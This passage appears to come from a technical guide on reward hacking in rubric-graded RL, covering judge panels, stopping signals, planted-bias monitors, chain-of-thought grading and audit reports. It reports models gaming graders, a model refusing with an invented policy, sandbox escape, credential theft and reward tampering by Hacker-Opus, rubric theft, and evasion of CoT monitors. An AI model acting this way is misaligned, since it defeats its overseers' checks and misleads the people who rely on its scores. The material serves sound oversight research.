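Under the weak judge, the training score rose sharply, while the panel's score rose much less and then levelled off. In medicine, the panel's score rose from 0.246 before training to 0.379 at step 250, then fell to 0.360 by step 450. By the panel's measure, then, training with the weak judge improved the model for about half of the run. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern in medicine, starting near 39% and climbing by about 25 points.

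Scores on HealthBench, which uses rubrics written by doctors, are consistent with the panel's judgments. When the medical model was trained with the weak judge, its score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. When it was trained with the strong judge, its final score was 0.316.

A developer should pay more attention to the trend in the exploitation rate than to its level. Judges make mistakes and a model's answers vary, so some new credits will be false even if the model isn't gaming the rubric. The rate can also rise without any increase in false credits if real improvement slows. For example, if new false credits stay at 39 while real ones fall from 61 to 21, the rate goes from 39% to 65%. The developer should therefore also record the counts. In this study, the number of false credits did grow, and the weak judge gave about seven times as many as the strong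 one.

The exploitation rate also leaves out false credits that began at an earlier checkpoint. In their experiments with Rubric Dropout, Yang and colleagues tracked the share of all criteria that the training judge passed and a stronger judge rejected, whether or not the credit was new. They measured this every 20 steps on questions unlike those used in training. They also tracked the full-rubric score on the training subject to check that dropout wasn't just slowing the model's learning.

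Mahmoud and colleagues trained each configuration only once, so they don't know how much the results would vary between runs. Differences of a few points could be due to chance, but chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the weak and strong judges, which appeared in both subjects.

### Three ways a judge gives false credit

Across the four main runs, the training judges gave 53,447 credits that the whole panel rejected. Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 explain each credit in a sentence, then had a smaller model sort the explanations, which fell into three types. The examples here are invented for the clinic question.

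| Error | Share | Criterion | What the answer contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing a criterion when only part of it is met | 36.0% | States an objection and explains how it affects the conclusion | "Some might say that the reminders worked." |
| Treating implied content as stated | 34.6% | States that the clinic counted late cancellations the same way in both months | "The two months are comparable." |
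| Matching the topic instead of the claim | 29.4% | States that bookings fell by a quarter | "Bookings varied between the two months." |

These shares hardly changed during training and were nearly the same for both judges and both subjects. The grading prompt had told the judges to pass a criterion only if the answer met every part of it, so this instruction is not enough to prevent the first error. It may be safer for the judge to mark each part separately and for a program to award the points only if every part passes.

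The classification assumes that the panel was right. GPT-5.4, a panel member, was told that the training judge had been fooled, so it could not report that the training judge was correct.

### A stopping signal from the model itself

Running a panel is expensive. Even if each call marks a whole rubric, 300 answers and three judges require 900 calls per checkpoint. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore propose a second measure, the self-internalization gap, which uses only the model in training:

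1. Put the rubric in the model's prompt and have it write ten answers to each test question.
2. Calculate the average log-probability per token that the model gives each answer when the rubric is in the prompt.
3. Calculate the same figure for the same answer when the prompt contains only the question.
4. Subtract the second step's figure from the third's, and average over all the answers.

In symbols,

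Δ(t) = average of [ℓ_prompt − ℓ_rubric]

where ℓ_prompt is the figure without the rubric and ℓ_rubric is the figure with it. If an answer averages −0.50 with the rubric and −0.80 without it, the gap is −0.30. This means that each token is typically e^(−0.30), or about 0.74, times as probable without the rubric. If the gap later shrinks to −0.10, the ratio is about 0.90. The closer the gap is to zero, the more the model answers a plain question as it would if it could read the rubric.

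A shrinking gap between scores with and without the rubric in view is a good sign if reading the rubric leads to better answers. In medicine, the panel gave the untrained model 0.75 when the model could read the rubric and 0.25 when it couldn't. Mahmoud and colleagues checked this in the two runs with the weak judge. The scores with the rubric in view stayed high throughout training, so the gap shrank because the answers written without it improved.

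A developer can use the gap as a stopping signal by keeping the checkpoint where the gap is closest to zero. That checkpoint came midway through training with the weak judge, while with the strong judge the gap kept shrinking to the end. In all four runs, the chosen checkpoint was within 100 steps of the one the panel scored highest. The training judge's score peaked at or near the last checkpoint in every run, so it provided no signal to stop early.

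Stopping at the right time made a modest difference. In the weak-judge medical runs at three model sizes, choosing a checkpoint by the training judge's score lost between 0.45 and 1.81 points of panel score out of 100, while choosing by the gap lost at most 0.13. For comparison, the smallest model had gained about 13 points by its peak.

Measuring the gap can't reveal a bad rubric. If the rubric requires only four non-empty fields, a model shown the rubric will fill in four fields, and the gap will close as the model learns to do so without seeing it. An outside auditor usually can't calculate the gap, since it requires the model's token probabilities at every checkpoint.

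### When the judge is right but the rubric is incomplete

Mahmoud and colleagues also used 500 prompts to compare the original medical model with the version trained with the strong judge. Three judge models preferred the trained version on 85.8% of the prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged without it. The judges also rated both models from 1 to 7.

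| Quality | Original | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The trained model's answers were nearly three times as long, averaging 5,778 characters compared with 2,086. The instructions for judging without the rubric may have exaggerated the difference in scores. They included a conciseness rating and a rule that a long list with several errors should score below a shorter, fully accurate answer. These standards are sensible for medical advice, but they were certain to count against the trained model. No doctors compared the two sets of answers.

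The overall rating fell in all four runs, but a stronger training judge made the drop smaller. In medicine, the rating fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively.

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the cause is what the rubrics reward. An answer meets a presence-based criterion by containing something, such as three symptoms or advice to see a doctor. An absence-based criterion, as they use the term, requires the answer to be correct or to leave something out. A language model sorted 12,956 criteria into these types. Presence-based criteria carried 90.2% of the weight and absence-based criteria 8.6%. On average, an answer could fail every absence-based criterion and lose less than a tenth of the points.

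Training raised the weighted share of presence-based criteria met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence-based criteria met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers rose most, from 25.6% to 60.4%. A model can add "consult a healthcare provider" to any answer without knowing anything about the patient.

Among answers to the same prompt, those that met more presence-based criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more claims (0.44) and more incorrect claims (0.20). The share of claims that were incorrect was almost uncorrelated with the number of criteria met (−0.01), which suggests that the extra errors came mainly from making more claims.

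Mahmoud and colleagues say that these correlations don't establish a cause. Testing the explanation would require training a model on rebalanced rubrics. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found a similar reversal and attributed much of it to adding up separately scored criteria.

The reversal was weaker on HealthBench prompts, where the overall rating without a rubric fell by only 0.24 points. This may be because the answers to these prompts grew only 1.7 times as long. Mahmoud and colleagues connect the weaker reversal with HealthBench's rubrics, which give 22.5% of their weight to absence-based criteria. That explanation is less likely because the model had not trained on those rubrics and the judges who gave these ratings didn't see them.

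### Testing a monitor on planted biases

In an ordinary training run, nobody knows exactly when gaming began, so it is hard to say whether a monitor caught it in time. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a test environment called CHERRL to solve this problem. It plants a known bias in the reward:

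training reward = clean score + 0.5 × b

The clean score comes from an ordinary judge with a rubric. A second judge sets b to 1 if the answer has a chosen feature and to 0 otherwise. The researchers tried four features: particular words, a particular layout, phrases of blessing, and self-praise. They date the start of gaming to the first step at which the difference between the two rewards and the share of high-scoring answers with the feature both pass their thresholds. Because the date depends on the thresholds, they tried 12 pairs and used the most common result.

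Qwen3-4B was trained on instruction-following and health questions with each of the judge's biases. Gaming appeared in six of the eight runs, starting anywhere from step 68 to step 478. In the other two, the model never learned to exploit the bias, perhaps because it rarely produced the feature the judge favored. A run without gaming therefore doesn't show that the judge is unbiased. When gaming appeared, it tended to start earlier if the favored feature had accompanied good answers early in training. Headings and filled fields may therefore be risky, since careful answers often have them too.

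Wang and colleagues then tested detectors that could see the prompts, answers, rubrics and training scores, but not the clean scores. Their own detector is a language-model agent that compares early and late answers, guesses what the shortcut might be, counts how often it appears, and searches for the training step where its use began to rise sharply. The best version's estimates of that step were off by an average of 20 steps per run, compared with 33 to 70 for general coding agents. Two simpler monitors, which read each step in isolation, missed the gaming in three of the six runs.

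All six runs contained gaming, so this comparison can't measure how often the detectors would raise a false alarm. The agent also recognises the shortcut from answers late in the run, which is easier than noticing it as it begins. A developer can still test a monitoring setup by adding a small bonus for a stock phrase in a trial run and seeing whether anyone notices.

### Gaming that outside judges also reward

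A reference panel is useful only if the answers that fool the training judge don't fool the panel too. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, show that the same answers can fool both a training judge and an outside judge. Their outside judge was gpt-oss-120b, which Mahmoud and colleagues used as their strong training judge. Liu, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its scores, then used these models as training judges.

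Some training judges gave a score without reasoning first. In most cases, the models trained against them came to receive the top score of 9 from these judges, while the scores gpt-oss-120b gave them eventually fell. Using larger judges only delayed this. Giving a training judge a rubric for each question raised its agreement with gpt-oss-120b from 87.8 to 89.7 out of 100, but the models still gamed the judge.

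Other training judges learned from gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning and reasoned before scoring. This time gpt-oss-120b's scores rose as well, slowly at first and then quickly after 700 to 1,000 steps. The training had worked by the usual test of comparing the training judge's scores with gpt-oss-120b's.

The trained Llama-3.1-8B gave useless answers. When a user asked for a 350-word essay on habits that lead to success, it refused on the grounds that platform policy forbade the request. It then wrote a line marking the end of its response, followed by praise for the refusal as correct and a quotation from an invented policy that banned exactly this request. Liu and colleagues inspected over 100 of the model's answers and found that it used this strategy consistently. They rewrote gpt-oss-120b's instructions several times to target the strategy, but gpt-oss-120b still failed to detect it.

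GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training, also overrated the trained model's answers. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark in which a judge compares two answers, it preferred them to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time. This ranked the 8-billion-parameter model above Gemini 2.5. The model scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts, but another Llama model, trained against a judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 86.2%, close to OpenAI o3's 86.8%.

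How well gaming transfers from one judge to another seems to depend partly on how similar the judges are. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges without gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning, models trained against those judges fooled them but not gpt-oss-120b. Two Qwen models also did less well on Arena-Hard than the Llama model trained in the same way. These results support using a panel of judges from several developers, none of which has supplied training data for the training judge.

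Even that may not be enough. Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs ended before step 500, and the sudden rise in Liu and colleagues' experiment came later. Steps in the two studies aren't directly comparable, but the panel may never have been tested on a model trained long enough to fool it. The most reliable protection is to have a person read some answers. Anyone who read ten of the Llama model's refusals would have known that something was wrong.

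### Keeping the reasoning out of the grader's view

Developers can also withhold a reasoning model's chain of thought, the text it writes before answering, from the training judge. If the judge grades this text, the model may learn to write reasoning that looks good to the judge, which makes the text less useful for finding out what the model is doing. OpenAI says it aims not to grade chains of thought during reinforcement learning, and it expects them to become harder to monitor under enough pressure from such grading.

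In Mishra and colleagues' multiple-choice experiment, the reward ignored the reasoning, so the mismatch between correct calculations and the wrong answer, option A, remained visible. If a judge had rewarded reasoning that supported the chosen letter, the models could have learned to remove the mismatch.

The training judge would see only the form's four fields and the answer. A separate monitor would read the chain of thought, and its findings would go to the developer, not into the reward. If the Counterargument field contains an objection that appears nowhere in the chain of thought, someone should investigate, although the model may have thought of the objection while writing the form.

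Developers can easily break this separation by accident. OpenAI found that it had graded chains of thought while training several models, including GPT-5.4 mini. Its analyses showed no clear loss of monitorability, though it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, an outside review, mostly agreed. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, an error at Anthropic exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function during Claude Mythos's training. The error also affected two earlier models and went unnoticed for a long time. A developer can check whether chains of thought are reaching the judge by placing a unique string in some of them and searching for it in everything the judge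 receives.

Rewarding only the answer can still lead a model to write misleading reasoning, as in the TRACE experiments, where a model "corrected" its result to match a planted answer. OpenAI reports in its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra that models of this class could evade its chain-of-thought monitors under adversarial conditions, mostly when testers told them to. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment.

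### When to stop and what to inspect

A developer should write down the stopping rule before training starts, because a rising score makes it tempting to continue. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. In *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, written for a Chinese financial news site, 卜 reports that the same guidelines require a run to pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. OpenAI's alerts are about unsafe behaviour in general, but an automatic pause would also be a suitable response to rubric gaming.

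The measurements in this section suggest the following procedure:

1. Set aside about 300 questions and a panel of judges from several developers. Record the original model's answers and scores.
2. Every 20 to 25 steps, have the current model answer the same questions. Record the training judge's score, the panel's score, the number and share of false new credits, and the average length of the answers.
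3. At the same checkpoints, ask the panel to compare the current answers with the original model's, without showing it the rubric.
4. Pause if the training score has risen over three checkpoints while the panel's score, or its preference for the current answers, has stalled or fallen.
5. Read a sample of answers at every pause, and at regular intervals even if nothing seems wrong.

Waiting for three checkpoints is a compromise between stopping too late and reacting to noise. With 300 questions, a preference near 50% has a margin of error of about six points, so a drop from 50% to 46% at one checkpoint could easily be noise.

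What to inspect depends on which scores have separated.

| Panel with rubric | Panel without rubric | Likely problem | What to inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stalls or falls | Any result | The training judge gives false credit | New credits that the whole panel rejects, sorted by criterion |
| Rises | Falls | The rubric leaves out something important | Length, false claims, disclaimers, and criteria that only reward inclusion |
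| Rises | Rises | Possibly none, or gaming that fools every judge | Refusals, self-praise, invented rules, and text addressed to the judge |

The reader should sample some of the highest-scoring answers, where a shortcut is most likely to appear, and some answers at random. If one answer in ten uses a trick, 30 random answers have about a 96% chance of including at least one that does. Reading the sampled answers beside answers to the same questions from early in training makes gradual changes in style easier to see.

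If the reader finds gaming, the developer should repair the judge or the rubric and resume training from a checkpoint saved before the trick became common. Resuming from the latest checkpoint may not work, because GRPO has nothing to reinforce when every answer in a group uses the trick and fails. The developer should also test the chosen checkpoint on new questions, because the checkpoint that scored best out of 20 on the old questions probably did so partly by luck.

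## Reporting the result, and how far it holds when no grader is visible

A clinic manager reading an audit report usually hasn't seen the test answers, the judge's prompt or the model's training history. The manager can't tell from "82% of answers passed" alone what an answer had to contain to pass, or how many bad answers would have passed too.

### What an audit report should contain

The report should open with the claim, worded so that it could be shown false. "The Counterargument field gives a fact about this question that could lead a reader to doubt the conclusion" can be tested, while "the model considers alternatives" is too vague. The report should then give the form and the checker in full, including the prompts, the criteria, the rule for combining the criteria, and the version and settings of any judging model. Changing a judge's prompt effectively creates a new checker, so the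 old error rates may no longer apply.

The auditor should then state whether the developer trained the model against the checker, whether anyone chose the model version or the prompt by its score, and whether the prompt names the fields. An outside auditor can usually confirm only what is in the prompt, and so should identify which of the other statements come from the vendor.

An audit report should give the number of test answers alongside each error rate, and include the control for any test of whether the reasoning affected the answer. It should also state how the auditor counted answers that looked like gaming, who paid for the audit, and who could change its text. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, disclosed in its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published text. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result,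 but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight, because OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on confidential information.

Here is a short specimen for the four-field example, with invented numbers.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The Evidence and Counterargument fields contain material specific to the question. |
| Sample | 600 random questions from those that clinic staff asked in August, with the deployed model and settings |
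| Form and checker | The four-field form. A program requires text in every field, then a judge decides whether Evidence and Counterargument meet the claim. Full prompts and versions are in an appendix. |
| Exposure | The prompt names the fields. The vendor says that it did not train the model on this checker, but it chose the prompt from ten drafts by their pass rates. |
| Pass rate | 492 of 600, or 82% (95% interval 79–85%) |
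| False passes | 90 of 300 label-only answers, or 30% (25–35%) |
| False failures | 15 of 300 reasoned answers, or 5% (3–8%) |
| Test of the reasoning | A false figure in the Evidence field changed 12 of 200 answers. Rerunning the unedited forms changed 1. |
| Suspected gaming | Two reviewers read all 492 passing answers and agreed that 36 were label-only. Counting these as failures lowers the pass rate to 76%. |
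| Funding and review | The clinic paid. The vendor checked the draft for confidential details but could not change the conclusions. |

The 82% is not the share of answers that meet the claim, because the checker makes errors in both directions. If s is that share, P the pass rate, α the false positive rate and β the rate at which good answers fail, then

P = s(1 − β) + (1 − s)α

and therefore

s = (P − α) / (1 − α − β) = (0.82 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30 − 0.05) = 0.52 / 0.65 = 0.80

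The two kinds of error nearly cancel here. When sampling error in all three rates is included, the 95% interval for s is roughly 74% to 86%, about twice as wide as the interval for the pass rate. The denominator is J in Rad and colleagues' equation, and the estimate becomes useless as J approaches zero.

The formula also assumes that the checker passes the model's own label-only answers as often as it passed the auditor's. That is doubtful when the vendor has chosen a prompt by its pass rate, so the reviewers' reading is an important check. If 80% of the 600 answers meet the claim, 120 should fail, and a checker with a 30% false positive rate would pass about 36 of those, which matches the number the reviewers found in this example.

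The specimen supports this conclusion: "With the form in the prompt, an estimated 80% of answers to staff questions from August gave evidence and an objection specific to the question. The audit did not check whether they were correct, and it did not establish that the stated evidence usually determined the answer." Reporting that "the model weighed evidence and objections in 82% of cases" would overstate the result, because text in a field does not prove that the model weighed anything, and the 82% is not corrected for false passes.

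### How the scoring rule can decide the result

The auditor could treat the 36 suspect answers in any of three ways.

| Treatment of suspect answers | Result |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 456 of 600, or 76% |
| Leave them out | 456 of 564, or 81% |
| Count them as passes | 492 of 600, or 82% |

If the clinic's contract requires 80%, the vendor meets it unless the suspect answers count as failures. An auditor who decides how to count those answers after seeing these figures is in effect deciding whether the vendor passes.

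METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, published in June 2026, is a much more extreme case. METR was trying to estimate the model's 50% time horizon. *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (eWeek, 2026) explains that this is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies that the task disallows. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. In another, it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software.

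| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is more than twenty times the lowest, and METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, only five of METR's 228 tasks were designed to take 16 hours or more, so a few changed verdicts can change the estimate a lot. METR relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

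Each of METR's rules has a drawback for measuring ability. Counting cheating as failure can understate what a model can do, because a model that cheated might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts is neutral only if the model cheats equally often on easy and hard tasks. The choice is simpler in a format audit, because the claim is about what the answers contain. A label-only answer lacks the required content whether or not the model could have supplied it, so it should count as a failure.

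The method of detection matters too. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave agents programming problems they could easily cheat on, for example by hard-coding the expected test results. The researchers checked for cheating with extra hidden tests, a judging model, and a program that detects edits to the test files, then compared these methods with human review. The judging model was highly effective in clear cases, and the hidden tests added very little. A stock counterargument is often less clear-cut than an edited test file, so the report on a format audit should include a few borderline answers and the reviewers' verdicts on them.

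### Training a model on flawed graders

Even a careful report covers only the answers a model gave during testing. NIST, the US standards agency, advises evaluators to think about loopholes in their tasks because models may have learned to exploit them in training. It is harder to establish whether that learning also affects ordinary use.

*Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026) describes Hacker-Opus, a model the size of Claude Opus, Anthropic's large model. The researchers trained it on 80 environments, which are sets of automatically scored tasks, taken from Anthropic's real training. They knew that all 80 had flaws that let a model earn a high score without doing the tasks as intended. They consider Hacker-Opus a plausible stand-in for a model whose developer had made little effort to prevent reward hacking.

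Hacker-Opus learned to cheat in training, and it also behaved much worse in other tests with a clear grader. In simulated security tests, it broke out of its sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain it), stole credentials, and attacked other organisations' systems to obtain an answer key. The version from before this training never carried out an unauthorised attack. Hacker-Opus was also willing to tamper with its own reward, and it gave advice on building bioweapons when doing so would satisfy a grader. In its chain of thought, it expressed a strong desire for a high score.

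Hacker-Opus appeared aligned when there was no clear grader or no way to earn reward by misbehaving. Qi and colleagues found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotaged research, or pursued reward beyond the task at hand. They warn that normal behavioural tests would hardly have revealed the problem.

The comparison with the earlier version is good evidence that the training caused the change, but weaker evidence about other models, because the researchers deliberately chose flawed environments and call their link between reward hacking and recent real security incidents tentative. But flawed environments are not rare. During one large training run, the developers of *Avalon-M1* (2026) made 305 fixes across 114 collections of environment code. One public environment revealed the names of hidden tests in its feedback, and another kept reference solutions where the model could read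 them.

*Supervised finetuning on low-harm reward hacking generalises* also reports that gaming spread from some graded tasks to others. After researchers fine-tuned models to game tasks where cheating did minor harm, the rate of successful gaming on tasks where cheating did serious harm rose from 28% to 78%. All the tasks were synthetic and similar in structure, so the result doesn't show what happens in ordinary conversations.

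These findings suggest that an audit using the four-field form could underestimate or overestimate how well a model reasons in ordinary use. If the checker only requires text in each field, a model that pursues reward may write stock sentences under test but give a manager a more thoughtful answer in ordinary use. If a strict judge reads the fields, the same model may look for a real objection only when it expects the judge to read its answer.

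A model may also give label-only answers for reasons unrelated to pursuing reward. If it picked up stock sentences by imitating formatted examples, it would probably write them wherever the form appears, with or without a grader. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, noting that a model can cheat through a narrow habit, such as always skipping difficult tests, without reasoning about its reward.

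### Models that reason about their graders

Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking if its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. In one of their examples, a model late in training was asked for a random odd number. Next to the request was a stray block of data indicating that a grader rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should choose an even number and answered 4.

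Its written reasoning revealed the motive in this case, but a model can act on a belief about its grader without mentioning it. An auditor also can't settle the matter by writing "nobody will grade this" in the prompt, because the model may not believe it. The researchers therefore changed the model's beliefs through training:

1. They wrote synthetic papers, news articles and textbooks in which graders reward one style of Python code, while another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers a different style.
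2. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on these documents, and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies ordinary coding tasks and counted how often each used the first style.

The grader gap is the first copy's rate minus the second's. If the first copy uses the style 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. A model that ignored both authorities would have a gap near zero, and one that followed OpenAI's leadership would have a negative gap. The two authorities need opposite preferences because a model might use a style more often just from having read a lot about it.

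They applied this to several versions of OpenAI's o3, saved during a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. The grader gap tended to grow as training went on, while the gaps between other authorities stayed near zero. As a check, they measured a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to reward hack. Its gap on one coding style was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The gap changed much less in a second reward-hacking model, based on Kimi K2.5, which fitted Redwood's impression that this model had learned the behaviour less thoroughly.

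The same method affected honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that the task couldn't be finished without it. The model's beliefs about what the grader rewarded had far more effect on whether it kept its promise in the late version of o3 than in the early one. Such a model could score high on honesty just because it expected honesty to earn the reward. These were intermediate versions from one training run, so released models may behave differently.

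Other evidence suggests that newer models also reason about tests and graders. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activations detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes. METR reports that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned substantially about its evaluation environment. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a survey by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking and then searched the internet for the answers. Anthropic documented two successful attempts and sixteen failed ones on BrowseComp, a test of web research.

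MIRI also cites METR's finding that Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of task attempts in an early version of another test, using various methods to steal the grading rubric from the testing software. If the model being audited can use tools, the auditor should therefore keep the rubric out of its reach and check the logs for attempts to find it. A model without tools can still guess that four fixed headings before a short answer are part of a test.

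### Comparing audited answers with ordinary ones

An auditor can partly measure the effect of a visible grader by asking the same questions with two prompts. One prompt mentions that a judge will score the form. The other is the clinic's normal prompt, which has the same form but doesn't mention scoring. People who don't know which prompt produced each answer then read both sets.

Suppose 240 of 300 answers contain a real counterargument when the prompt mentions a judge, and 180 of 300 do when it doesn't. The rates are 80% and 60%, and the 95% interval for the difference is about 13 to 27 points. The auditor should report 60% as the better estimate for ordinary use. If the rates are the same, mentioning the judge had no visible effect, but the model may have recognised a test both times.

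Answers from real use avoid much of this problem. If the clinic can lawfully share its logs, the auditor can draw a random sample of questions that staff asked before anyone planned the audit. Some of the answers may not contain the form, so reviewers should look for the evidence and the objection anywhere in the text. Staff questions will also be vaguer than those an auditor would write, which may partly explain any difference from the audit results. Rerunning the logged questions under the audit prompt would separate the effect of the questions from the effect of the prompt.

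### Why cheating rates from other tests don't carry over

A vendor might try to skip this work by citing a published comparison of models. A prominent one is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan released in December 2026. It covers 20 models and measures the share of runs in which an agent cheats to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan's overview page lists recent releases, and *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, a Bulgarian news report from Fakti.bg, gives the highest figures.

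| Model | Runs with cheating | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | Gray Swan |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | Gray Swan |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | Fakti.bg |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | Gray Swan |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | Gray Swan |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | Fakti.bg |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | Fakti.bg |

The differences between the top and bottom of the table are too large to dismiss as noise. However, Gray Swan sells security services to several of the companies it ranks. Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI among its clients, and notes that Gray Swan co-founder Zico Kolter sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Gray Swan's launch announcement (2026) says that the company pays for its public evaluations itself, keeps full editorial control, and has a published policy on conflicts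 of interest. It keeps the test items private so that they don't end up in training data, but this also makes them harder for outsiders to check.

These percentages don't estimate how often a model will write a label-only answer. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes what Gray Swan counts as cheating, such as an agent interfering with its own scoring, meeting a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or acting without permission. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of build files deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and didn't report it. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) similarly tests whether agents skip verification steps, infer answers from nearby data, or tamper with the functions that evaluate them. An agent can write "I assume that the data are reliable" without doing any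 of these things. A model could score 0.8% on Gray Swan's scenarios and still fill a third of its Counterargument fields with stock sentences.

The average also depends on which scenarios the designers chose. A model that cheats in every run of one scenario and never in the other 24 scores 4%, and so does a model that cheats in one run out of 25 in every scenario. The clinic would need to know whether its own task resembles the one scenario where the first model always cheats. *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs* tested OpenAI and Anthropic models in four scenarios and found that the results were also highly sensitive to the prompt.

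Reports from everyday use don't give the missing rate either. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents. A language model classified 217 of them (6.0%) as reward hacking. Nobody has verified the complaints, and the 6.0% is a share of complaints, not of uses. Complaints may also miss cases that users don't notice, such as when a manager receives a plausible stock counterargument.

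A low cheating rate may still be a reason to expect fewer label-only answers, if cheating and label-only answers both come from a general tendency to pursue scores. Someone could test this by running the same format audit on all 20 models in Gray Swan's comparison and checking whether the two rankings agree. Even a close match would only help predict which models will do better, and the clinic would still have to measure how often a model gives label-only answers on its own form.
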